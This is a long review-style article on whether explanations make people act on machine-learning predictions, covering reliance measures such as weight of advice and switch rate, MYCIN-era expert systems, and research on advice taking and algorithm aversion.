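# Explainability and whether people act on a model's predictions

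## Acting on a model's prediction and how it is measured

Doctors, loan officers and university administrators often see a machine-learning model's prediction when making a decision. Such a model is a computer program trained on past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a patient will soon have a heart attack or a student will drop out. Because the person makes the decision, even an accurate prediction has no effect unless they act on it. Computer scientists and psychologists have studied when people follow or ignore these predictions, and how much an explanation affects that choice.

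A nurse might read a patient's history and estimate a 30% chance of a heart attack in the near future, then see a warning on the screen that the model predicts one. The warning is an expectation violation, meaning a prediction that differs from what the person expected, and alone it does not include a reason. The nurse can ignore it, accept it outright or settle on a figure in between. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) gave healthcare workers a task of this kind in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*.

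A long-held view is that people in the nurse's position ignore advice they cannot understand, and that a good explanation persuades them to follow it. On this view, an explanation makes a person feel that they understand the prediction, this feeling raises their trust in the model, and trust leads them to act on the prediction. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) reports that many studies assume that explanations raise trust. This assumption is called the explainability-trust hypothesis, and experiments on it have given mixed results. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of measurement methods, describes a longer chain in which explanations improve the user's mental model (their working picture of the system), and a better mental model leads to better performance and to well-placed trust and reliance. The review calls this scheme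 deficient as psychology and uses it mainly to identify what researchers need to measure separately.

Studies need to measure understanding, trust and action separately because any one of them can be missing when the others are present. A nurse may read an explanation and understand no more than before. A clear explanation may also fail to increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of the behaviour of a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue system, and neither of two kinds of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. People may also trust a system without acting on its recommendations much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system with how often they took its recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted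 for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

People can also act on an explanation without trusting the model more. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. About half of them also saw the words that most influenced the model's prediction. When their first answer was wrong and the model's advice was correct, people who saw the words switched to the advice in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for those who didn't. The two groups scored 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale of trust.

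### Feeling, attitude and behaviour

In this field, an explanation is the text, highlighting or figure that accompanies a prediction and gives a reason for it. Very often it is feature importance, a weighted list of the parts of the input that counted for or against the prediction. For example, a nurse might see three old diagnoses in colour and the rest of the patient's history in grey.

Perceived explainability is how well a person feels they understand why the model made its prediction, whether or not they actually do. "Explainability" alone can also refer to actual understanding. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), for example, cites a definition of it as the degree to which an observer "can understand the reason behind a decision". *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) distinguishes perceived from actual understanding and recommends measuring both.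 Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand the admission algorithm". They measure actual understanding with a test, often by having people predict what the model will do with new cases. The results can differ, since people often overestimate how well they understand a complicated system. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that someone may report being satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

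Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, regardless of how people feel about the explanation. Suppose the model warned about the patient mainly because of age, but the explanation lists diabetes. The nurse knows that diabetes damages the heart, so the prediction makes sense to her. Perceived explainability is then high even though fidelity is low. This can happen even when the warning is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and an incorrect prediction with a correct explanation. Some researchers do not aim for fidelity. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues document, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it.

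Trust is a person's attitude towards the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A person can trust a single prediction or the model as a whole, a distinction that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin drew in 2016. Reliance is whether the person follows the advice. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference between trust and reliance with a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available, and another who trusts the adviser in general but turns down a particular proposal. Trust makes reliance more likely, but self-confidence and perceived risk also affect the decision.

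People can also verify a prediction without learning how the model made it. The nurse, for example, can examine the patient for signs that the warning is correct. Someone who can easily check advice may have little use for an explanation.

### When the advice is wrong

If models never erred, researchers could simply count how often people follow them. They do err, so a high rate of following may be good or bad. Two facts about each case, whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it, give four outcomes:

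| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the patient is about to have a heart attack and the nurse sticks to an estimate of 30%, the nurse is underrelying on the model. Overreliance would be calling the cardiologist because of the warning when the patient is healthy. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

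The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice, and researchers disagree about whether this matters. If the nurse already believed, wrongly, that the patient was in danger before the model issued the same false alarm, the nurse's final answer would match the wrong advice, but the advice would not have caused it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted such a case as overreliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who count a case only if the advice differed from the person's first answer. Overreliance percentages computed in these two ways are therefore hard to compare, even where the experiments used similar tasks.

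### Answering twice

To know what a person thought before seeing the model's prediction, the experimenter has to ask. The usual procedure, called the judge-advisor system, comes from psychologists' work on how people take advice from one another. The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, and in these experiments the advisor is the model. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical version. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they gave a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

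Other experiments show the case and the advice together. This is quicker and closer to many real screens, but it leaves only one answer to analyse. If the nurse sees the history and the warning together and writes down 52%, the experimenter can't tell whether the warning had any influence, because the nurse might have written 52% anyway. Comparing the average answer with that of a second group who saw no advice gives the average effect of the advice, but doesn't identify the cases in which it changed someone's mind. Probably for this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for a first answer before showing the advice, though a few of those also ran a version without one.

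Asking people for a first answer may change the behaviour under study, because it gives them a position to defend. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, cite a clinical imaging experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and others, in which participants who answered first agreed with the model less often than those who saw its advice immediately. In Spillner and Ringe's own data, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. Judge-advisor experiments therefore probably understate how often people would follow the same model in ordinary use, when its advice appears immediately. Whether following the model less often is better or worse depends on how often the model is right.

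### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved towards the advice. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between first estimate and advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The model in the heart attack study gave only a yes or a no, so the researchers coded its warning as 100. The nurse starts at 30, sees the warning and ends at 52. That is 22 points out of a possible 70, which gives a weight of about 0.31. The weight would be 0 if the nurse stayed at 30 and 1 if the nurse moved to 100.

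The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula's denominator is then zero. Panigutti and colleagues had to drop two of their 31 participants for this reason, as both had answered 100 before seeing any warning. When the first estimate is close to the advice, small changes produce large weights. Someone who goes from 98 to 99 on advice of 100 scores 0.5, more than the nurse who moved 22 points. And because the formula uses absolute distances, a nurse who reacts against the warning and drops from 30 to 8 also scores 0.31.

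Researchers handle these cases by convention. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasts made with advice, excluded cases in which the first forecast and the advice were less than five units apart, and limited the remaining values to the range from 0 to 1. The average weight for one of its AI advisors was 0.41. Estimating a single weight from the pooled forecasts instead gave 0.55 for the same advisor. If two experiments differed by that much because of how they calculated the weight, readers could easily mistake the gap for a difference in how people used the advice.

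Coding a warning as 100 can also understate how much a nurse relied on it. A sensible nurse may take the warning to mean that the chance of a heart attack is about 80%, and raise an initial estimate of 30% to 80%. The weight of advice is then 50/70, or 0.71, even though the nurse fully accepted a reasonable reading of the warning. The measure also does not account for whether the advice was right, so a weight of 0.31 may reflect underreliance in one case and overreliance in another.

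### Switch rate

Many decisions are a choice between separate options, such as admitting a patient or sending them home. For these, researchers use the switch rate, which is the share of cases in which a person changes to the advice when it differs from their first choice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists both the switch rate and the weight of advice as standard measures of reliance on AI.

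The switch rate counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the model, because overall agreement can make people seem to follow the model more than they do. Suppose a nurse gives a first answer on 100 patients, and the model gives the same answer on 70 of them. On the other 30, the nurse switches to the model's answer 12 times, for a switch rate of 12/30, or 40%. The nurse's final answers now match the model's on 82 of the 100 patients, but a colleague with the same first answers who never saw the model's advice would still match it on 70.

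People hardly ever change their first answer when the model's prediction matches it. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants predicted which university students would drop out, and changed their answer in 0.68% of the cases where the model's prediction matched it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) did not show participants matching predictions, after a trial with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that matched the model's.

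Agreement also affects whether people look at the explanation. Participants in the dropout experiment spent about half as much time on their final answer when the model agreed with them. In one of the explanations, the researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of the participants who were shown that explanation missed the instruction. The model had agreed with the first choice of every participant who missed it. An experiment in which model and participant mostly agree is therefore a poor test of explanations, because many of the participants will not have read them.

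When participants in that experiment disagreed with the model, they switched to its prediction 42.9% of the time. More importantly, they switched more often when the model was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they could only partly tell good advice from bad.

Both rates are necessary, as the hotel review experiment shows. Without explanations, participants who were wrong at first switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases, and those who were right at first switched to wrong advice in 28.1%. Schemmer and colleagues take the other 71.9%, in which participants kept their right answer, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people who tend to keep their first answer whatever the model predicts would produce the same figures. The group that saw the highlighted words switched to right advice in 38.9% of cases and to wrong advice in about 31%.

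A single total for appropriate reliance has the opposite weakness, because it can rise when people follow more of a model's advice, right or wrong. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and people follow it 60% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. They follow right advice 48 times and reject wrong advice 8 times, which makes 56 good outcomes. If they instead follow right and wrong advice alike 70% of the time, the total rises to 62. A similar effect may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell them apart.

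## Explanation as a condition of acceptance in expert systems (1970s to 2006)

In the 1970s, builders of expert systems developed the view that people ignore advice they cannot understand. An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as choosing antibiotics or assessing loans, using knowledge that its programmers collected from specialists. In the classic design, this knowledge is written as if-then rules, a rule interpreter determines which rules to try, and a database holds the facts of the current case. People could read the rules because people had written them, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules from past cases.

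Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, the best-known expert system, to help physicians identify the organism causing an infection and choose drugs to treat it. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes it as the first expert system with a real ability to explain itself.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

In one of MYCIN's rules, being round and gram-negative (not holding a standard laboratory stain) was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty of 0.8, that an organism was *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could name one and checked their conditions. An unknown condition became a new goal, which the program pursued by trying more rules or asking the physician.

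Physicians could not always see the point of these questions. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the physician typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. The program had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection had also begun outside the hospital, there would be strong evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the higher goal of identifying the organism, and the rule that connected the family to that goal.

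The physician could also type HOW, followed by the number of any fact on the screen. For the organism's use of oxygen, the program displayed the rule behind that conclusion and its certainty. For the stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

To produce these replies, MYCIN kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and whether each rule had succeeded. The record formed a tree, so WHY moved up a branch and HOW moved down one. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic components and written an English template for each, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing a description of it.

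These explanations had high fidelity, because they showed the rule the program was using. But a rule connected a condition to a conclusion without giving the medical reason for the connection. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's builders, calls these missing reasons "support knowledge". Their absence mattered most in teaching, because students did not already know the rules and needed more than a reminder of them. Lacave and Díez also point out that a long chain of rules was hard to turn into a coherent argument.

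### Why the builders expected physicians to refuse unexplained advice

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, one of its creators, added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the programming language he was using. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify to a physician the question the program was asking.

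In 1973 Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an essay that greatly influenced them. His group had built a program that gave advice on diagnosing acute kidney failure. It made good decisions, but Gorry did not think this was enough to make such a program useful. He argued that for experts to use and improve a program directly, it had to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand. It also had to identify the facts and steps it had used, so that the expert could correct them.

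Gorry's argument was therefore largely about correction. MYCIN's builders extended it to physicians who would only use the program, and expected explanations to encourage them to accept its advice. According to the retrospective chapter, the need for explanations "seemed immediately intuitive". The reason given is that people who understand how a system handled several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new ones. The builders added that physicians are morally and legally responsible for treatment, so they must understand a recommendation well enough to answer for it. This second argument would hold even if physicians were happy to follow unexplained advice.

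The project later asked physicians what they wanted. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, collected questionnaires from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a 1980 course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians. They rated 15 possible requirements for a computer system that gives clinical advice, on a scale from −2 to +2. These are some of the average ratings:

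| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

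Teach and Shortliffe found that physicians rated explanation the most important of 15 system capabilities. They concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

The survey can't show that physicians valued explanations above ordinary accuracy. Both statements about accuracy said that a system should never err, which few physicians would expect even of a colleague, and no statement was about whether a system should be right more often than a physician. The survey also recorded only what physicians wanted from a system before using one, not whether they turned down any advice.

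Physicians may also have resisted because they worried about being replaced, and a good explanation would not necessarily have reassured them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the same survey, at least 81% of respondents accepted computers for uses such as patient monitoring and consultation, but only 32% accepted them as substitutes for physicians.

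Later writers nevertheless treated the survey as evidence of how physicians behave. Lacave and Díez cite it to support the claim that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they cannot understand how the machine obtained it. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* that researchers after MYCIN assumed all such systems needed explanations, without a theory of why people would use them.

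### Trace, justification and strategy

In the early 1980s, researchers tried to supply what MYCIN's explanations left out. William Swartout developed XPLAIN to improve the explanations of a program that advised on the heart drug digitalis. XPLAIN stored causal knowledge about the drug and could give the reason for a step as well as the step itself. William Clancey's NEOMYCIN stored its plan for reaching a diagnosis separately from its medical facts, so it could also explain the plan. This work led to a division of explanations into three types, which Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) define by their content in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*.

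Suppose an expert system for auditors concludes that a company has set aside too little money to cover bills its customers will never pay. The three types of explanation might look like this:

| Type | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The facts and rules that led to the conclusion | Customers now take 75 days to pay, up from 45, and the reserve has not changed. If payment slows, the reserve should rise. |
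| Justification | The underlying reason for the rule | The longer a bill goes unpaid, the less likely the customer is ever to pay it. |
| Strategy | The overall plan for solving the problem | Check the accounts where an error would matter most, then look for changes since last year. |

Traces were the most common type of explanation because a system could generate them while reaching its answer. Justifications were rarer because someone had to add knowledge that the program often didn't need. Strategy explanations were rarer still because they were difficult to generate and present.

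Some researchers stopped trying to reproduce the system's reasoning in its explanations. Lacave and Díez describe REX, a 1992 prototype by Wick and Thompson that treated explaining a result as a separate task from reaching it. Wick and Thompson argued that human experts do not recount every step they took to solve a problem, and sometimes add arguments they did not use to solve it. This kind of explanation can be easier to follow than a trace of the system's reasoning, but it is somewhat less faithful to that reasoning.

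### Ye and Johnson's auditors

By the mid-1990s there was still little evidence that explanations made people more willing to accept a system's advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether explanations had this effect on 20 practising auditors. The auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system auditing a hypothetical medical products company. The researchers had written the system's conclusions and explanations.

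According to Mueller and colleagues, all the auditors had more than six years' experience, and a practice case introduced them to the three types of explanation. The auditors rated how strongly they believed each of six conclusions, could then open a trace, a justification or a strategy explanation, and rated their belief again. Because they gave the first rating after seeing the conclusion but before seeing any explanation, the change between the two ratings reflected the explanation and not the advice alone.

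Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. The auditors also preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time reading them.

Ye and Johnson based the experiment on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, and backing is the reason for accepting the warrant. In the example of the unpaid bills, the claim is that the reserve is too small, and the data are the slower payments and the unchanged reserve. The warrant is that a company should set aside more when its customers pay more slowly. The backing is that old bills are less likely to be paid.

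An auditor who already accepts the warrant needs only the trace. Another auditor might object that the company's customers are large hospitals, which pay late but always pay. Showing this auditor the rule again would not help, because they doubt the rule itself. A justification gives them the backing, which they can weigh against what they know about hospitals. A strategy explanation may persuade them that the system was thorough, but it does not support this claim. On this account, justifications work best because experienced professionals are more likely to question a rule than to miss how the system applied it.

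Twenty auditors are enough to detect a large and consistent change, especially when each person's second rating is compared with their first, but too few to estimate precisely how much better one type of explanation is than another. The auditors also chose which explanations to open, which complicates the comparison. If they opened justifications mainly for conclusions they were ready to believe, justifications would look more persuasive than they are.

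Simulating the system ensured that every auditor saw the same carefully written text and that no software fault could affect the results. Because the text was carefully written, the experiment shows what good explanations can do, but it provides less evidence about the chains of translated rules that real systems often displayed. The auditors also could not learn from experience how often the system was right, as they would with a system they used every week.

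A more basic limitation is that the study measured the auditors' belief in the system's conclusions, not whether they believed the right ones. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to extend to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. There, a convincing justification for a wrong conclusion is especially dangerous because checking is unlikely to expose the error.

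### The explanation effect

Researchers in auditing had already begun to worry about the explanation effect, psychologists' finding that people who explain why something might be true tend to become more confident that it is true. The effect is a particular problem for auditors, whose job is to be sceptical. An auditor may read a system's explanation to look for faults and instead become more convinced of the conclusion.

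Laurie Swinney was concerned that a favourable assessment from an expert system would make auditors less sceptical and their audits less effective. In 1995 she studied this with 41 professional auditors. As Mueller and colleagues describe the study, the auditors read printouts from an expert system that assessed whether a lender had set aside enough money for bad loans. Swinney compared the influence of the system's explanations with that of explanations the auditors wrote themselves.

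Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors' reliance on expert system output*, found that auditors relied too much on an expert system, and relied on it more when its assessment was negative. She had predicted this from the auditors' position in their firms. Auditors must defend their judgements to colleagues, and a conclusion based on experts' knowledge is easy to defend. Because accounting firms are cautious, a warning is easier to defend than a reassurance. MYCIN's builders expected physicians to be too reluctant to accept advice, but these auditors accepted it too readily, for reasons that had little to do with understanding it.

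The wording of an explanation can also change how closely people follow advice. Gönül and colleagues gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast of the next value and a range in which it would probably fall. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but the explanations were either short or long, and either confident or tentative. The students kept closer to the forecast ranges when the explanations were long and when they were confident. Gönül and colleagues saw this as a way to overcome people's reluctance to use good forecasts. But a developer could just as easily write a long, confident explanation for a poor forecast. In later experiments, such as one described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, explanations increased agreement with wrong advice.

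### When people read explanations

An explanation can only persuade someone who reads it, and many systems displayed one only on request. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of experiments and theory, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people want explanations when something looks wrong to them, when they want to learn, or when they lack knowledge they need for the task. Even then, people will not use an explanation that takes too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat recommended making explanations specific to the case and either displaying them automatically, where this would not be intrusive, or putting them behind a link.

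In the dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, results differed between explanations that appeared automatically and those that users had to request, which suggested that even one keystroke could affect whether people looked at them. Including justifications also improved users' ratings of features that the justifications did not affect, such as ease of use. Favourable ratings of an explained system may therefore partly reflect a good general impression rather than a better understanding of its advice.

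Gregor and Benbasat also concluded that well-designed explanations improve performance and learning. The evidence for this can be hard to interpret because people often choose how many explanations to read. In *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001), people who made more use of explanations solved problems better. The explanations may have helped, but more diligent people may also have read more of them and done better anyway.

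Experience also affects how people respond. *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) compared 18 professional loan analysts with 27 students who had studied accounting. Working in groups of three, they used a simulated system to rate six aspects of a loan applicant's finances from 1 to 10. The researchers had built the system from the reasoning of senior analysts, who had agreed on a rating for each aspect. The experts' and students' initial ratings were about equally far from the senior analysts' ratings. After using the system, the student groups differed from the senior analysts by a total of 4.9 points on average, and the expert groups by 6.8.

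The experts were more willing than the students to argue with the system. When it concluded that the company had accepted slower sales relative to its assets in return for higher profit margins, one analyst objected that bad management might explain the slow sales. Nah and Benbasat suggest that experts defend their existing opinions partly because their professional self-image is at stake, but this objection was also a reasonable criticism of the system's argument. The study counted the senior analysts' ratings as correct, so it could not distinguish stubbornness from justified disagreement. It also compared only 15 groups, and because every group had access to explanations, the difference between experts and students does not show what the explanations contributed.

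In a larger experiment, published in 2006, 146 insolvency professionals (64 partners or managers and 82 more junior staff) used a working expert system. The system offered general explanations while they entered information about a case, and explanations of its recommendation afterwards. People followed the recommendation more often when explanations were available. Junior staff used the general explanations and definitions more often, while senior staff more often looked at the reasons for the recommendation.

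Senior staff who used these reasons followed the recommendation more closely, especially those who used them more. So experts are not always hard to persuade, and may respond to reasons that address a specific conclusion. But experts already inclined to accept a recommendation may instead have looked up its reasons to document their decision. Following a system more closely also doesn't necessarily mean relying on it appropriately.

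## Why people discount advice whose reasons they cannot see (1997 to 2019)

People give too little weight to advice from other people as well as from computers. Psychologists began measuring this in the 1990s. Their main explanation is that people can examine the reasons for their own opinions but usually not the reasons for anyone else's. MYCIN's builders had given a similar explanation for physicians. On this account, a nurse who ignores a model's unexplained warning is treating it much as she would an unexplained remark from a colleague.

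### How far people move towards advice

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, had people estimate how many cattle in Britain a virus had infected, using a map that showed the affected area and, by its colour, how dangerous the virus was. People first practised with the correct answers. Then, without the answers, they saw estimates from others who had done the same task, and mostly moved 20 to 30% of the way towards them. According to Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, this was the first study to report a weight of advice.

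A later experiment found a similar average weight of advice, 0.27. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's answer beside their own and gave a final answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. At the average weight, a student who first answered 1905 and then saw 1830 would give a final answer of about 1885. The midpoint, 1867 or 1868, would be closer to the correct date, 1869.

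The students had no good reason to favour their own answers, because their advisors were on average about as accurate as they were. Combining two people's answers partly cancels their errors when those errors are independent. If each person's errors also average zero and have variance σ², a final answer that gives the advice a weight of w has an error variance of (w² + (1 − w)²)σ². Ignoring the advice leaves the variance at σ², and a weight of 0.5 halves it. A weight of 0.27 reduces it to 0.61σ², so even a small move towards the advice gives most of the benefit. The average error in Yaniv's experiment fell from 56 years to 45, and Yaniv calculated that giving the advice more weight would have reduced it only slightly further.

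Discounting advice increases error much more when the advice comes from an accurate model. If the model's typical error is half the person's, the best weight for its advice is 0.8, which reduces the variance to 0.20σ². If the person gives it a weight of 0.27, the variance is 0.55σ².

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attributed discounting to people knowing their own reasons but not the advisor's. A student who answered 1905 may remember something that supports the date, but sees only a number from the advisor. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more evidence for their own view. The more accurate half of Yaniv's students did give the advice less weight (0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half). But this would also happen if people simply had some idea of how good their own answers were.

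People can also learn to follow an advisor without seeing any reasons. In one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could work out how reliable their advisor was. Pálfi and colleagues report that participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.52 when the advisor was good and 0.26 when the advisor was poor. Most explanations increase the weight of advice by less than this.

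By the time Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed this research in *Advice taking and decision-making*, many experiments had found that people undervalue advice. The average weight given to advice across experiments is now nearly 0.4, which is somewhat higher than in the early experiments but still below one half.

### An experiment with swapped answers

If people favour their own answers because they can recall the reasons for them, they should not favour an answer they wrongly believe is theirs. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this by asking 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showing them their own answers beside those of other participants. For Brazil, they labelled the person's real answer as someone else's and an arbitrary number as the person's own. About three-quarters of participants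 did not notice.

These participants had reasons only for the number presented as advice, so the theory predicts that they would move most of the way towards it. They moved 39% of the way, compared with 23% on the other questions, but still favoured the number presented as their own, which they had never chosen. Some of the extra movement may have come from familiarity, because people tend to believe statements they have met before. In a second experiment, both numbers were answers the person had given earlier, though for different countries, and people moved only 26% of the way. People who had to answer quickly discounted the advice just as much, so it is unlikely that the discounting came from inventing reasons for the number they thought was theirs.

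This experiment probably understates the role of reasons. People who remembered why they had given an answer were the most likely to notice the swap, and the researchers excluded anyone who noticed from the analysis. Also, few people have many reasons for an estimate of life expectancy in Brazil, whereas an experienced nurse may have a dozen for thinking that a patient is well.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are wary of advice by default, because an advisor's interests may differ from their own. They cite experiments in which people discounted advice less when they could exchange arguments with the advisor or had reason to think the advisor was competent. An explanation might therefore persuade a nurse to follow a model even if she had ignored it for reasons other than the lack of an explanation.

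### Explained films and fallible aids

In the influential paper *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) studied MovieLens, a website that recommends films by finding users with similar tastes. They tested 21 ways of presenting a recommendation by asking 78 users how likely they would be to see the film. The most persuasive was a simple bar chart of the ratings that similar users had given the film. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right in the past was almost as persuasive, although it gave no reason for recommending that particular film. Some of the other explanations were no more persuasive than giving no explanation.

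These answers were about a hypothetical evening at the cinema. When Herlocker and colleagues later studied real choices, they could not establish that explanations helped users choose better films.

Later work on recommendations confirmed that wording can affect behaviour. Gai and Klesse (2019), in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, ran six experiments, two of them with readers of articles on the Chinese app WeChat. Readers clicked on a recommended article more often when the text said that people who liked the current article also liked the recommended one than when it said the two articles were similar. The advantage shrank or reversed when the other users seemed unlike the reader. Many recommenders combine both kinds of information, so a company can choose the more persuasive description without changing the recommendation or saying anything false.

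The second influential study, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), was about errors. Students looked at photographs of terrain, some of which contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid indicated whether it had detected one. The students initially assumed that the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who had learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

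Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin cited both studies in 2016 as evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept a computer's advice. The studies support that claim, but they don't show that explanations lead people to rely on that advice appropriately. In the soldier experiments, the explanation reduced underreliance on good aids but also increased overreliance on bad ones.

### The joke recommender

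Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared human and computer advice on which jokes another person will find funny, a task that should favour humans. According to *It's No Joke*, a news item about the research, they used 33 jokes and recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. People tried to predict which jokes their partner would like. The recommender used patterns in many people's ratings and had no information about what makes a joke funny or what the partner was like.

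A computer recommender system was more accurate than strangers, friends or family at predicting which jokes people would like. People were still reluctant to rely on it and preferred human recommenders, partly because they believed that how a human chooses jokes is easier to understand.

People saw human recommenders as more explainable than the recommender system and preferred them, even though they were less accurate. Lack of access to an advisor's reasons does not fully explain this preference, because nobody can observe a friend's reasoning directly either. But most people have chosen a joke for someone and can imagine how a friend would do it. They may be wrong about how the friend chooses, and the friend may choose badly.

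Yeomans and colleagues also gave some people a fuller explanation of how the recommender worked, comparing it to asking thousands of people about jokes and using their answers to find jokes that suit a particular sense of humour. People given this explanation felt they understood the recommender better and were more willing to use it.

Of the studies up to 2019, this one gives perhaps the best support for the view that people ignore advice they don't understand. It measured people's feeling of understanding separately from their preference, and an explanation increased both. However, the explanation described the method in general. It gave no reason for any particular joke and would not have helped people recognise a bad recommendation.

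A bad joke also does very little harm, and people may want a joke to come from a person for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Yeomans and colleagues attribute only part of the aversion to a lack of understanding.

### Errors, self-confidence and blame

A rival explanation is that people discount a model's advice because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed participants forecasts by a statistical algorithm, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

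A lack of explanation can't account for this difference, because participants who had not seen the algorithm's forecasts had no better explanation of how it worked. One possible reason is that people expect algorithms to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes how people with this expectation take a single error as proof that the whole system is faulty, but blame a person's error on circumstances. The experiments with the camouflaged soldier suggest that an explanation can help by giving people a reason to see an error as limited to certain cases.

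In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Adjusting a forecast gives people some control over it but does not help them understand how the algorithm produced it, so explanations are not the only way to make people more willing to use an algorithm.

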